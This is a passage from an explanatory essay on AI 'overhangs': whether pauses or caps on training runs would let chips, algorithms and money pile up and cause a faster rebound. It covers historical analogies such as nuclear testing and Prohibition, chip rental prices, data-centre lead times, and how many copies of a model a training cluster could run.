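Another kind of spare capacity could come from inefficiency in the first AGI. If its developers used inefficient algorithms and a very large number of chips, the AGI might discover methods a hundred times as efficient and run a hundred times as many copies on the same machines. It isn't clear whether this would be worse if AGI arrived early or late. A later AGI would have more chips to use, but human researchers would already have found more of the easy improvements.

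In the essay, OpenAI also said that it might become important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It expected the final stages of a takeoff to be fast even if the beginning was slow. So the company seemed to want an early start followed by caution near the end, although limiting computing power at that point could also create an overhang.

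*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is more explicit that preferring short timelines also requires believing that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year beforehand. Even if slow takeoffs are safer and short timelines make them more likely, a short timeline might still be worse overall because it leaves fewer years to prepare.

### A cap on training runs

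Restraint can create an overhang even when no idea is missing. Suppose governments forbid any training run above a certain size. Companies still sell the models they already have, so they still need chips. Chip designers keep improving their chips, partly because video games, robots and scientific research also need them. Researchers test better training methods in runs small enough to be legal. As AI products earn more money, companies can afford larger runs. When the limit ends, they can put the better chips, the better methods and the extra money into the same run.

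Opponents of a pause point out that it's much easier politically to limit training than to limit chip design, because chips have so many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, chips would become 16 times as cost-effective during a ten-year cap on training, and 256 times as cost-effective during a twenty-year cap. With Wiblin's more recent figure of a 30% annual fall in cost, they would become about 35 times as cost-effective in ten years and 1,250 times in twenty.

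People who make this case fear that a sudden jump would leave little time to find and fix faults. Developers who gain one unit of ability a year for ten years can study each system before building the next, and can use the systems they trust to help test the new one. If they gain nothing for nine years and ten units in the tenth, they might study only one or two systems. The total progress would be the same, but the most capable systems would all arrive within a few months of each other.

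Under a cap on training, companies could still let existing models work for longer on each question as computing became cheaper, so users would see some improvement. Governments could also raise the cap in stages. In the invented example from earlier, the overhang was worth about two years of ordinary progress. If developers used it over four years rather than one, it would add only about half a year's worth to each. Opponents of a pause doubt that a government under commercial and military pressure would manage to raise the cap so gradually.

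Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. One possible harm he lists is a large overhang of chips or algorithms, which could make progress explosive when the pause ends. His own calculations, which consider only the interests of people alive today, often favour moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Chips would accumulate during that pause too, but his calculations include no penalty for the extra hardware, and the risk of launching falls as safety work continues. The omission may not matter much for the pauses of months or a few years that he mostly recommends, but it would matter more for the longer delays he recommends in some high-risk cases.

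The size of an overhang also depends on how much a restraint covers. Bostrom describes a broader proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for governments to ban advanced AI, its computing infrastructure, and research into better algorithms. If governments could enforce all three bans, neither chips nor ideas would accumulate much. But enforcing a ban on algorithm research looks far harder than inspecting large data centres, since researchers can test many ideas on a small number of chips. A ban that failed to stop this research could therefore leave an algorithmic overhang but few chips to exploit it.

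*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats the maximum speed of takeoff as depending on three overhangs, in investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and on how quickly developers can use up each one. In this model, shrinking one overhang means enlarging another. On short timelines, either pausing only software efficiency work or increasing investment can make the fastest possible takeoff much faster. Spending heavily now would reduce the investment overhang, but it would also leave developers with more chips for running AI researchers when takeoff began.

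### The 32,000-fold estimate

In one online debate, a critic of pauses estimated how much the available effective compute might grow during three years without large training runs. The estimate began with a graphics card. Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about four times as good at running AI models as the RTX 3090 before it. Three more generations of the same kind would make a chip 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as good, so a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing. For comparison, the training compute of GPT-4 was roughly 64 times that of GPT-3. The critic then assumed that algorithms would improve by at least as much as hardware, which gave another factor of 64, and that companies would double the amount they were willing to spend each year, which gave a factor of 8:

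64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

The hardware figure is the easiest to fault because it assumes a new generation every year. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in early 2025. At that pace, three years cover about one and a half generations, or a factor of 8 if each is four times as fast as the last. Even that is probably too high, because calculations per dollar rise less than speed if faster cards also cost more. With the cost per calculation falling 30% a year, the factor over three years is only about 2.9.

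The algorithmic factor is easier to defend. Cunningham and colleagues assume a tripling each year, which gives a factor of 27 over three years. The next table also includes results for the lowest and highest of the growth estimates already mentioned. It uses the critic's figure for spending but replaces the critic's other two figures.

| Growth over three years | Original estimate | Algorithms 2.5 times a year | Algorithms 3 times a year | Algorithms 10 times a year |
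|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar | 64 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 64 | 16 | 27 | 1,000 |
| Spending on the largest run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Effective compute | 32,768 | about 360 | about 630 | about 23,000 |

The middle estimate is about fifty times smaller than the original, though the highest is close to it. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about algorithms, which are also hardest for outsiders to measure. Someone who believes the tenfold figure can still reach the alarming conclusion without relying on the mistaken chip schedule.

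All of the growth described above would also have happened without a pause. The original inputs imply that effective compute grows 32-fold every year, so three uninterrupted years would also bring it to 32,768 times its starting level. If spending on training kept tripling each year, as it had in the past, instead of doubling, effective compute would end up higher without a pause than with one. A pause delays the growth, and the risk comes from how much of it developers could then use at once.

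Some of the progress in the table would also be used along the way, because developers under a cap on the size of training runs could still use better algorithms in the runs that remained legal. If they used half of the middle estimate's algorithmic progress, measured in orders of magnitude, the unused part would be a factor of about 5.2 rather than 27, and the overhang would be 2.9 × 5.2 × 8, or about 120. That is 2.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.5 in the original estimate, but it is still bigger than the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

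The spending factor is the weakest of the three for a long pause, because it requires companies to become more willing to pay for giant training runs during years when they aren't allowed to do them. Critics of the overhang argument think demand for chips and research would fall instead. Without any increase in spending, the overhang in this example would be about 15.

### Trading time now for time later

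People can also apply the overhang argument in reverse, to a speedup in AI progress. In a discussion about whether safety-minded researchers should avoid improving AI, one participant suggested that making AI look a year better today might bring AGI only half a year closer. Better AI attracts money and people, but building chip factories, training new researchers and developing useful products all take time. These would speed up by less than a year, and AI would then advance more slowly than before while they caught up.

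For example, suppose an advance gives the world next year's AI this year but brings AGI forward by only half a year. People lose a year with weaker systems and gain half a year between the stronger systems and AGI. These effects cancel out if a year at the later stage is worth twice as much as a year now. More generally, if a share f of the advance carries through to the date of AGI, the effects cancel out when time at the later stage is worth 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much. If f is 0.8, people gain only a fifth of a year, so time at the later stage must be worth five times as much.

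The same reasoning applies to restraint. If a one-year slowdown now delays AGI by only six months, developers recover the other six months by moving faster later, which would be a moderate overhang effect. The figure of one half was a guess, and the true fraction should depend on which activities the restraint slows. A rule that holds back only training runs might delay AGI by much less than half the rule's length, while one that also holds back chip factories could delay it by nearly the rule's full length.

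Later years may be worth more. Bostrom expects safety work to improve quickly once researchers can study an actual AGI, with the fastest gains lasting weeks or months and further rapid gains lasting perhaps a year. He then expects progress to return to roughly its earlier pace. If he is right, extra time at that stage is very valuable, but only up to a point, and someone who gave up five years now to gain two and a half later would make only ordinary progress for much of the time gained.

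The person who proposed the half-year figure didn't think it justified speeding up AI in 2023. They thought faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3, released in 2020, and harmful since then, though less harmful than it would be if it didn't slow later progress. There is also some evidence against such a slowdown. Preliminary, unpublished research on past advances in AI and other technologies found no sign that a large advance slowed later progress. The data were limited, and the technologies were still improving steadily, so a field near its limits might behave differently.

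The effect probably also varies between kinds of research. Some ideas are fairly obvious and quick to apply, such as having a model write out its reasoning before answering. Holding back such an idea hardly delays AGI, because somebody else will soon find it and everyone can adopt it at once, but it makes the improvement more abrupt. A delay in building a new chip factory is much harder to make up, because construction takes years whenever it starts.

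## The case that catching up would be partial and slow

If a delayed chip factory is harder to make up for than a delayed idea, developers coming out of a pause might recover some of the lost time but never all of it. People who take this view accept that overhangs exist but think their effect is smaller than that of the delay itself. They are nearly always talking about deliberate restraint, usually a cap on training runs that governments later lift.

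### Between a full rebound and none

Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts compares two deliberately simple models in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and companies jump back to it when a pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves companies two years behind permanently. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but says he doesn't know where.

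Catch-up speed is a convenient way to describe the middle. If progress merely resumes at the old rate, the speed is 1. A jump back to the curve means a very high speed for a very short time. At a speed of 2, companies regain one year of the delay every year. In general:

years spent catching up = years of delay recovered ÷ (catch-up speed − 1)

Suppose AGI is four years of ordinary progress away when a pause stops all progress for four years. In the partial case below, companies then work at twice the ordinary speed for two years, which recovers half the delay. The "final stretch" is the last two years' worth of ordinary progress before AGI, when the systems are most like the ones people worry about.

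| | AGI arrives | Years before the final stretch | Years in the final stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Year 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Jump back to the old curve | Year 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Partial catch-up | Year 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Old rate resumes | Year 8 | 6 | 2 |

If progress resumes at its old rate, the pause gives people four extra years without shortening their time with strong systems. If companies catch up fully with the earlier trend, people gain two years with weak systems and lose both years with strong ones. Partial catch-up gives people three more years with weak systems and one fewer with strong ones. That is a good trade unless a year with strong systems is worth more than three with weak ones, which some safety researchers believe.

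The timing of the pause matters too. If AGI were ten years of progress away, companies would use up the whole overhang well before the final stretch, which would then last its usual two years. A pause that began inside the final stretch would look better than the table suggests, because people would have the stronger systems during the pause.

Stein-Perlman notes that what happens to a leading company that pauses alone depends on the same question. It keeps most of its lead if companies jump back to the curve after a pause, but loses a year of lead for each year it waits if they resume at the old rate. So anyone who opposes a pause because they expect a full rebound should also think that a company gives up little by pausing alone, but people rarely hold both views.

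### What companies would not get back

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in training. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker a model trained with that many calculations in 2018 would have been. It would probably have been a lot worse, despite the same amount of computation, because nobody yet had the training data, engineering experience or methods for turning a text predictor into a useful assistant.

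He makes the same point about larger runs. A company would do better with a run of 10²⁸ calculations if it had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he can't say how much better. Larger runs bring new problems, such as keeping tens of thousands of chips in sync and noticing early that training has gone wrong. A company that skipped several sizes would face all of these problems at once, on its most expensive run so far.

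A cautious company would therefore probably do one or two intermediate runs before its full-size run. If each took six months, including the time to study the result, two runs would delay the full-size run until a year after the cap ended. Six months is only a guess, but some delay seems likely, and more chips would shorten it only a little.

He also thinks that progress in AI feeds further progress, and that a pause would weaken the process:

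- Better models earn more revenue, which pays for larger runs.
- Visible progress attracts investors.
- Researchers want to work where the best models are.
- AI tools speed up research.
- Users of capable models generate data that helps developers train the next ones.

One of his feedback loops would slow progress, because frightening abilities could make people reluctant to build more capable systems or lead governments to forbid them. He thinks the loops speed up progress on balance, so a company that had gone without them for several years would be further behind the old curve than you would expect from its stock of chips.

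The feedback loop through AI tools has probably become much stronger since he wrote in 2023, if METR is right that help from AI models has roughly doubled the pace of work at Anthropic. During a pause, researchers could keep using the models they had, but they would go without the extra help that newer models would have given them.

However, the feedback loops would start again when the pause ended. The first large training run would give researchers a better assistant, and its success would attract money and talent. The feedback argument is therefore a good reason to think companies would start further behind, but a weaker reason to think they would move slowly from there.

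### Whether demand would fall

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the rule of thumb that claims of a second-order effect outweighing a first-order one are sometimes correct, but readers should doubt them until they have looked at the details. According to the author, critics who think a pause would do more harm than good have to believe both that most progress in making AI safe will come from studying models close to superhuman, and that the rebound would be so fast that researchers would have less time to study those models than if nobody had paused. The author disputes only the second belief.

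The author mainly argues that a pause would reduce demand for everything that drives progress. With no large training runs to prepare for, companies would spend less on chip design, chip production, algorithm research and the software that supports big runs, and fewer people would enter the field. The author would be much less surprised by a spike after the pause if only one of these were held back while the rest continued at full speed, but expects all of them to slow down. The author also thinks much of the work has to happen in sequence, so developers might need nearly as long to finish it after a pause as they would have without one.

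The author's evidence is a shortage of AI chips in 2023. They thought it showed that chipmakers were cautious even in a boom, and would be more cautious still if their largest customers stopped placing big orders. The critic behind the 32,000-fold estimate replied that a shortage should make people expect a spike, since chips would keep improving in the meantime. The same critic later suggested that factories can't expand quickly, and that Nvidia had a near-monopoly and made more money by producing less. All of these explanations fit a shortage, so it is much weaker evidence than the author thought.

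Readers also disputed the claim that demand for chips would fall, since video games, robotics and existing AI models would still need them. One reader thought cuts to chip research would take a few years to have any effect because companies had already made commitments. The same reader doubted that students would avoid the field unless a pause lasted more than five years and people around the world expected it to continue. The point about games is weaker now that AI companies are Nvidia's main customers, but much of what they buy is for running existing models, which a cap on training would not forbid.

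The most important reply is that governments are much more likely to cap the largest training runs than to stop all AI research, and most other work would continue under a cap. One reader guessed that such a limited pause would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. The same reader pointed out that a cap would let smaller companies catch up with the leaders, which could give investors a new reason to put money into AI. The 90% figure isn't based on a calculation, but the reasoning is sound, and the falling-demand argument works best for a pause that is both broad and long.

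*Financial costs of an AI pause*, a forum post by an investor worried about their own portfolio, puts rough numbers on demand. In *Financial costs of an AI pause*, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The author assumes that spending on training falls by 90%, that AI abilities improve at a fifth of their normal pace, and that cheaper computing encourages people to use existing models more. The main results are:

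| | No pause | With pause |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue, 2027 | $930 billion | $930 billion |
| AI revenue, 2028 | $1.52 trillion | $911 billion |
| AI revenue, 2029 | $2.43 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
| AI revenue, 2030 | $3.84 trillion | $1.67 trillion |

Chipmakers lose 56% of their market value as soon as the pause begins, and a year later they are still down by about half. The model partly supports both sides of the argument. Investors have far less reason to pay for new chip factories, but companies still sell more AI services in the second year of the pause than before it. The model can't show whether there would be a rebound, because it assumes that regulation holds progress to half its unrestricted rate after 2030. The author also calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary.

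Some proposals for restraint would deliberately support demand. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they mostly publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would keep earning money and keep most of their reasons to buy chips. If they had used half their computing power to improve their models before the rule, lifting it would let them increase that work tenfold almost at once, using machines they already owned.

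The same rule would leave researchers few chips for testing new algorithms, so fewer untested ideas might pile up. The group also proposes a stricter stopgap, in which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. It warns that even then, companies might generate training data early and save it for later, and people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Compared with a cap on the size of training runs, a scheme like this would therefore probably produce a larger hardware overhang and a smaller algorithmic one.

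### How fast developers could use an overhang

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* also argues that an overhang does harm only if developers use it up faster than takeoff would have run without a pause. Suppose takeoff would have lasted two years. If developers need two years to use up the overhang, safety researchers lose no time with powerful models. If developers need three months, researchers could lose up to 21 months. The piece expresses doubt that anybody could use a large overhang that quickly.

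Any part of an overhang that consists of money would take time to use, because a company that came out of a pause with plenty of cash but no spare buildings would have to wait for construction. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI built its Colossus supercomputer in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical. A data centre several times larger usually takes one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion is on course to take four or five.

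A company could move chips already in data centres from serving customers to training within weeks, if it was willing to lose the revenue. Catching up would then have a quick part, limited by the number of chips already installed, and a slow part, limited by construction.

The author adds that people who worry about overhangs mostly expect a fast takeoff already, so an overhang couldn't shorten it by much. This is probably the weakest step in the essay. It may be true of many people in the debate, but it doesn't answer anyone who expects a slow takeoff. The author calls a very slow takeoff implausible and offers no argument. Forethought and Narayanan have both given reasons to think it could happen, and people who agree with them have the most time to lose from an overhang. In the earlier example where research stays hard after AGI, a sixfold hardware overhang cut a nine-year takeoff to less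 than four years.

### A search for overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs are common, other technologies should have had them. Stein-Perlman doubted there were any great historical parallels. His colleague Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for some.

He imagined a worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI abilities that was then completely lifted. If chips kept improving during the ban, a graph of AI ability would show steady growth, a flat stretch, and then very fast growth back to the old trend. He looked for this shape in several hundred graphs from two collections of data. One has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's cost and the quantity produced over time. The other has 21 case studies of how far technologies had advanced on some measure, such as speed. Whenever he found the shape, he checked whether something outside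 the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs, such as more powerful engines, had caused the growth after it. He also looked for technologies that governments had banned and then fully allowed again.

His short answer was "No." The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and barely resumed until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. Once somebody put a jet engine in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Few people were trying to break the record, and he suspects somebody would have used a jet engine sooner if it had mattered more.

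Alcohol in the United States was the clearest case of a ban that was later fully reversed. General manufacturing methods improved a lot during Prohibition (1920–1933), so brewers and distillers might have come back with much lower costs. A search found no good price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

Heninger offers several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments seldom remove restrictions completely. Young technologies also depend on hype, which a ban destroys. Investors might return quickly after a ban ends, but people who had changed careers would take longer. A ban can also slow progress in a technology's inputs. Jet engine makers didn't depend on selling to people who raced cars, but AI chip makers would lose important customers if companies couldn't train models.

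Nuclear power is his example of how little catching up people usually expect. Reactors became steadily cheaper during the 1960s, until stricter safety rules made them much more expensive. Supporters of nuclear power think looser rules could cut costs about tenfold, back to their 1960s level. A complete return to the old trend would cut them about a millionfold. Part of that gap is unrelated to regulation, because steel and concrete cost money and the trend could not have continued for that long.

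Several readers thought "no" was too strong a summary, since the land speed record closely resembles a partial overhang. More importantly, a reader of AI Impacts objected that the bottleneck in AI may be computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. Most other technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so a pause in research leaves nothing to catch up on. AI could therefore be an exception to a pattern that holds for almost every other technology.

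The search is also less informative than its several hundred graphs might suggest. Only technologies that stopped for an outside reason while their inputs kept improving could have shown an overhang, and there can't have been many of those. The lack of a clear example is evidence against a full rebound, but weaker evidence against a rebound of a third or a half, which would be hard to see in noisy data.

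Heninger found better matches for the shape in optical cables and particle accelerators, but he set them aside because the pauses came from difficulties with the technology itself. Cable designers had to make three changes at once to get from the third generation to the fourth. Progress stalled until they managed it, then quickly returned to the old trend and stayed there for more than a decade. This is quite good evidence that progress can jump when a missing idea has held it back, the case that worried Sandberg, but it is little evidence about the effects of government restraint.

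### Warships between the wars

One reader proposed navies as a better example. The great powers agreed at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 to limit their fleets, and the agreement lapsed in 1936. During the Second World War the United States built ten battleships and 141 aircraft carriers, most of them small escort carriers. The reader counted each escort carrier as 30% of a large one and calculated that American carrier strength grew about eightfold in four years. Aircraft had improved greatly during the treaty, so each new carrier was also more dangerous than an old one.

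Heninger looked up the total tonnage of many countries' navies. At first he saw what might be an overhang in the American figures and perhaps the Italian ones, but none for the other great powers. A naval history blogger then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, because they mixed warships with support vessels and in places seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also thought that the size of a navy mostly reflects the share of its income a country spends on ships.

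The blogger's simpler explanation for the carriers was the war. Without it, the United States would not have had more than thirty large carriers in 1945, with or without a treaty. This is a strong objection to treating the fleet as an example of overhang. Still, the reader expected an AI pause to end in a similar way, with rival powers abandoning it during a conflict and then spending as much as they could. If that happened, the spending would add to any chips and ideas that had accumulated. Even this reader thought that AI would be less advanced after a pause than it would have been without one.

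### Pauses that scientists and governments lifted

Nuclear testing gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped in late 1958 and two of them started again in September 1961. The three countries carried out about 170 tests in 1957 and 1958 combined, then roughly 70 in the last four months of 1961 and 175 in 1962. Testing therefore rebounded in 1962 to about twice its earlier average, a catch-up speed of about 2.

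The rebound was still incomplete. From 1959 to 1962 the three countries averaged about 60 tests a year, compared with 85 a year before the moratorium. The comparison is rough, because they had hurried to finish tests before the 1958 deadline, and in 1962 they were responding to a crisis over Berlin. The number of tests also measures activity, which governments can choose to increase, and is a poor measure of how good the weapons were.

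Preparation made a large difference when nuclear testing resumed. The Soviet Union began with a long series of atmospheric tests, and within two months it had set off the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States began with small underground tests and didn't return to atmospheric testing until April 1962. If AI companies spent a pause preparing their next training runs, they would probably look more like the Soviet Union. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests, which they continued.

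Biologists have paused research more often, and have usually come back to stricter rules. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The next year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety guidelines. Heninger notes that regulators have since relaxed some of these, but that the rules remain tighter than before the pause. Research still grew quickly, and by 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to produce human insulin. It's hard to say whether this growth was catching up, because the technique was only about a year old when the pause began and had no earlier trend to return to.

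Work on dangerous viruses resumed much more slowly. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, which can make viruses such as influenza more dangerous or easier to spread. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case review. By early 2019, officials had approved two bird flu projects. Reading and synthesising genes had become cheaper in the meantime, but researchers still had to wait for permission to use these better tools.

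## How much spare hardware there is

A rebound after a pause would need chips that developers could put into training quickly. This hardware overhang includes chips that are busy with other work, such as running models for customers, if their owners could move them to training. The overhang could therefore be large even when very few chips are idle and AI companies are short of computing power, as they were for much of 2026. Counting busy chips matters most when progress is slow because money or chips have run short, or because governments restrict training but let existing models keep running.

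### From overhang to shortage

In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), software entrepreneur Steve Newman describes what was already in place when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to new designs fairly easily. The same kind of chip suited language models. An enormous amount of text was already digital, and most office work happened on computers, so there was plenty for AI to take over. Newman compares this with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because many homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

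In this account, an overhang built up because the industry lacked a method that made it worth using existing chip factories for language models, not because anyone was holding AI back. Buyers of games and phones had already paid for the factories. This real example is a rough guide to how quickly developers can use up an overhang. Newman says the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year. Even at that very fast rate, the growth took more than four years, because the factories existed in 2022 but most of the chips did not.

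Growth has probably slowed since then. Newman also says that capacity doubles every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. At that rate it would have grown only about 170-fold between the start of 2022 and May 2026, when he was writing, so either it grew faster at first or his two figures measure slightly different things. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI fits the lower rate. It put growth in the company's stock of computing power, measured in dollars, at about 2.2-fold a year. Since computing gets about 30% cheaper each year, the number of calculations that stock could perform was growing roughly 3.1-fold a year.

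Demand has grown even faster, mostly because of agents. One instruction can keep an agent working for hours, and software engineers often run many agents at once. Anthropic and other companies responded by tightening usage limits or charging by use. When xAI couldn't use its Colossus 1 data centre, it handed the capacity to Anthropic.

### What rents reveal about idle chips

Owners with idle chips would normally cut the rent, so rents are probably the best public evidence on how many chips are idle. Chips usually lose value as better ones come out, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an October 2026 report of rising rents from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Since January, rents had risen by 160% for Nvidia's H200 chip, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. The firm invests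 in AI companies and benefits from good news about them, but the prices came from a separate data company.

GPU rental prices held up fairly well even after AI shares fell sharply in November. In the week to 28 November, the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour and the H100 and H200 also rose, while the top-end B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

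There were signs of weakness at the same time. ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports that SpaceX cut its short-term rents for small groups of chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The research firm SemiAnalysis also thought Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. Musk replied that Anthropic wanted more capacity, and that rents were falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large, well-connected clusters. Musk is selling the capacity, so his claim is weak evidence by itself. If he's right, the shortage is worst for those large clusters, which developers need to train frontier models.

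Export controls have made the amount of spare hardware vary by region. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts this year's supply of AI chips made by Chinese companies at up to 3.5 million, against demand of well over 5 million. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. Nvidia has also reportedly told its cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese firms. Some data centres in South-East Asia depend on Chinese tenants and may struggle to replace them, which would leave some of their chips idle. If the controls ended, Chinese companies would have money ready to spend but few unused chips of their own.

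### Memory, power and chip plants

Newman thinks the shortage could get worse, and that memory could be one of the first limits. One analyst he cites expects AI to use most of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's found that customers had already booked nearly all of the 2027 and 2028 supply of memory for AI systems. Moody's also found that connecting to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, so several American projects are trying to generate their own power.

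Epoch AI has estimated how such limits lengthen the wait between planning a model and releasing it, which it calls the lead time. The larger the investment, the further up the supply chain a developer has to go.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
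| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Down the table, the investment grows ten-thousandfold and the lead time rises from almost nothing to more than four years. Epoch's rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year comes from these figures.

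The delay is longer than the rule suggests. At its past rate of growth, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch thinks longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. Going from the roughly $15 billion OpenAI had already invested to a trillion dollars takes slightly less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would give a delay of only about two years. Epoch's estimate is five years because it assumes the delays accumulate. It expects investors to pay for a tenfold increase, wait to see what the new models earn, and only then pay for the next.

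The rule is approximate. Epoch's article also refers to eight months for each tenfold increase and says four months is plausible. Companies can save time by applying for permits before they have the money, and a government in a hurry could probably save more. Epoch doesn't expect any of this to prevent a slowdown.

Lead times also limit how much of an overhang can come from unspent money. Within about a year, a developer could only rent or buy chips or build the quicker kind of data centre, and even these are difficult during a shortage because others are already using the chips.

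### Chips that could change jobs

Chips that serve customers could move to training much sooner. Epoch estimated in 2025 that, even with longer lead times, leading AI companies could keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. If their total capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, training's share would have to grow by about 50% each year and more than double in two years, so it must have started well below half. Much of that period is now over, so there is probably less room left to shift chips to training.

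Whatever the share is today, it sets a ceiling on this part of the overhang:

largest one-off increase in training compute = 1 ÷ share of chips already used for training

A company that uses a third of its chips for training can at most triple its training compute by moving all the others over, and one that uses a tenth can at most increase it tenfold. Either increase would be noticeable, but much smaller than the fortyfold hardware overhang in the invented example of a four-year cap. In practice, the company would probably move only some of its chips, for a few months, so that it could keep serving customers.

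The share could fall without any government rule. The research firm Gartner attributes growth in spending on AI servers partly to a faster-than-expected increase in the work of running models. If the work of serving customers keeps growing faster than training, the ceiling will rise.

The 50,000 H200s that SpaceX is offering could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days if they are about as fast as Epoch assumes for H100s and run at 30% of their maximum speed. That is roughly six times as many calculations as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. At the asking price of about $5 an hour for each chip, the rent would be around $600 million. A single lease, which may or may not be renewed, could therefore support a training run that nobody could have attempted in 2023, although it would no longer be large for a leading company.

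New data centres could add much more. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wrote in August that recent gains had come mostly from more training on older clusters, and that "OOMs" (orders of magnitude) of new computing power were about to arrive. At Newman's rate of growth, though, total capacity takes almost two years to grow tenfold and almost four to grow a hundredfold. Hammond could still be right about an individual company if its next cluster is far larger than its current one.

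Some of the plans are large. The first Colossus drew about 300 megawatts, the developer Crusoe has been expanding a site in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts, and Meta designed its Hyperion cluster to exceed 1.5 gigawatts. SpaceX expects to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts in total at the end of 2026 and about 13 a year later. That growth would require spending about $390 billion in 2027, more than a third of what Moody's expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave to spend combined. SpaceX seems unlikely to manage all of this on time.

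Data centres that open on schedule are ordinary growth, and they would make progress faster but no more sudden than it has been. They become an overhang if something stops developers from training on them. A cap starting in early 2027 would coincide with the scheduled arrival of a lot of new hardware.

### Many copies of one model

An AGI could create another kind of hardware overhang even if no chips were idle beforehand, because the cluster that trained it could run many copies as soon as training ended. In the earlier illustration, the chips used for a training run of 10²⁷ calculations could run about 120,000 copies at human speed. Each copy could work 168 hours a week, about as much as four people working 40 hours each, so the cluster would supply the labour of roughly half a million full-time staff. If training had used only a third of the company's chips, all of its chips together could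 supply the labour of about one and a half million.

These numbers depend heavily on how much computing power each copy needs, and the first AGI may need a great deal. If each copy needed thirty times as much, there would be about 4,000 copies instead of 120,000, doing the work of around 16,000 people. That is still several times the research staff of any AI company, but it would change the pace of progress much less than 120,000 copies would.

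A shortage of chips doesn't remove this effect, but it means a company has to give up more to get it, because every copy that does research takes up chips that could serve a paying customer or run an experiment. The copies also need experimental results to work on, so a company probably couldn't use all its chips to run them. Even so, a company that believed its copies could improve the next model would have a strong reason to turn customers away for a while.

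A slower path to AGI does not necessarily make the effect smaller. If AGI needs a training run ten times as large, and each copy takes the same compute to run, there will be ten times as many copies on the first day. If the compute needed to run a copy grows as fast as the compute needed for training, the number of copies stays the same. If AGI takes longer because research is hard, the number could stay the same or rise, depending on whether the extra compute produces a bigger model or just a better-trained one.

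### The fall in AI shares

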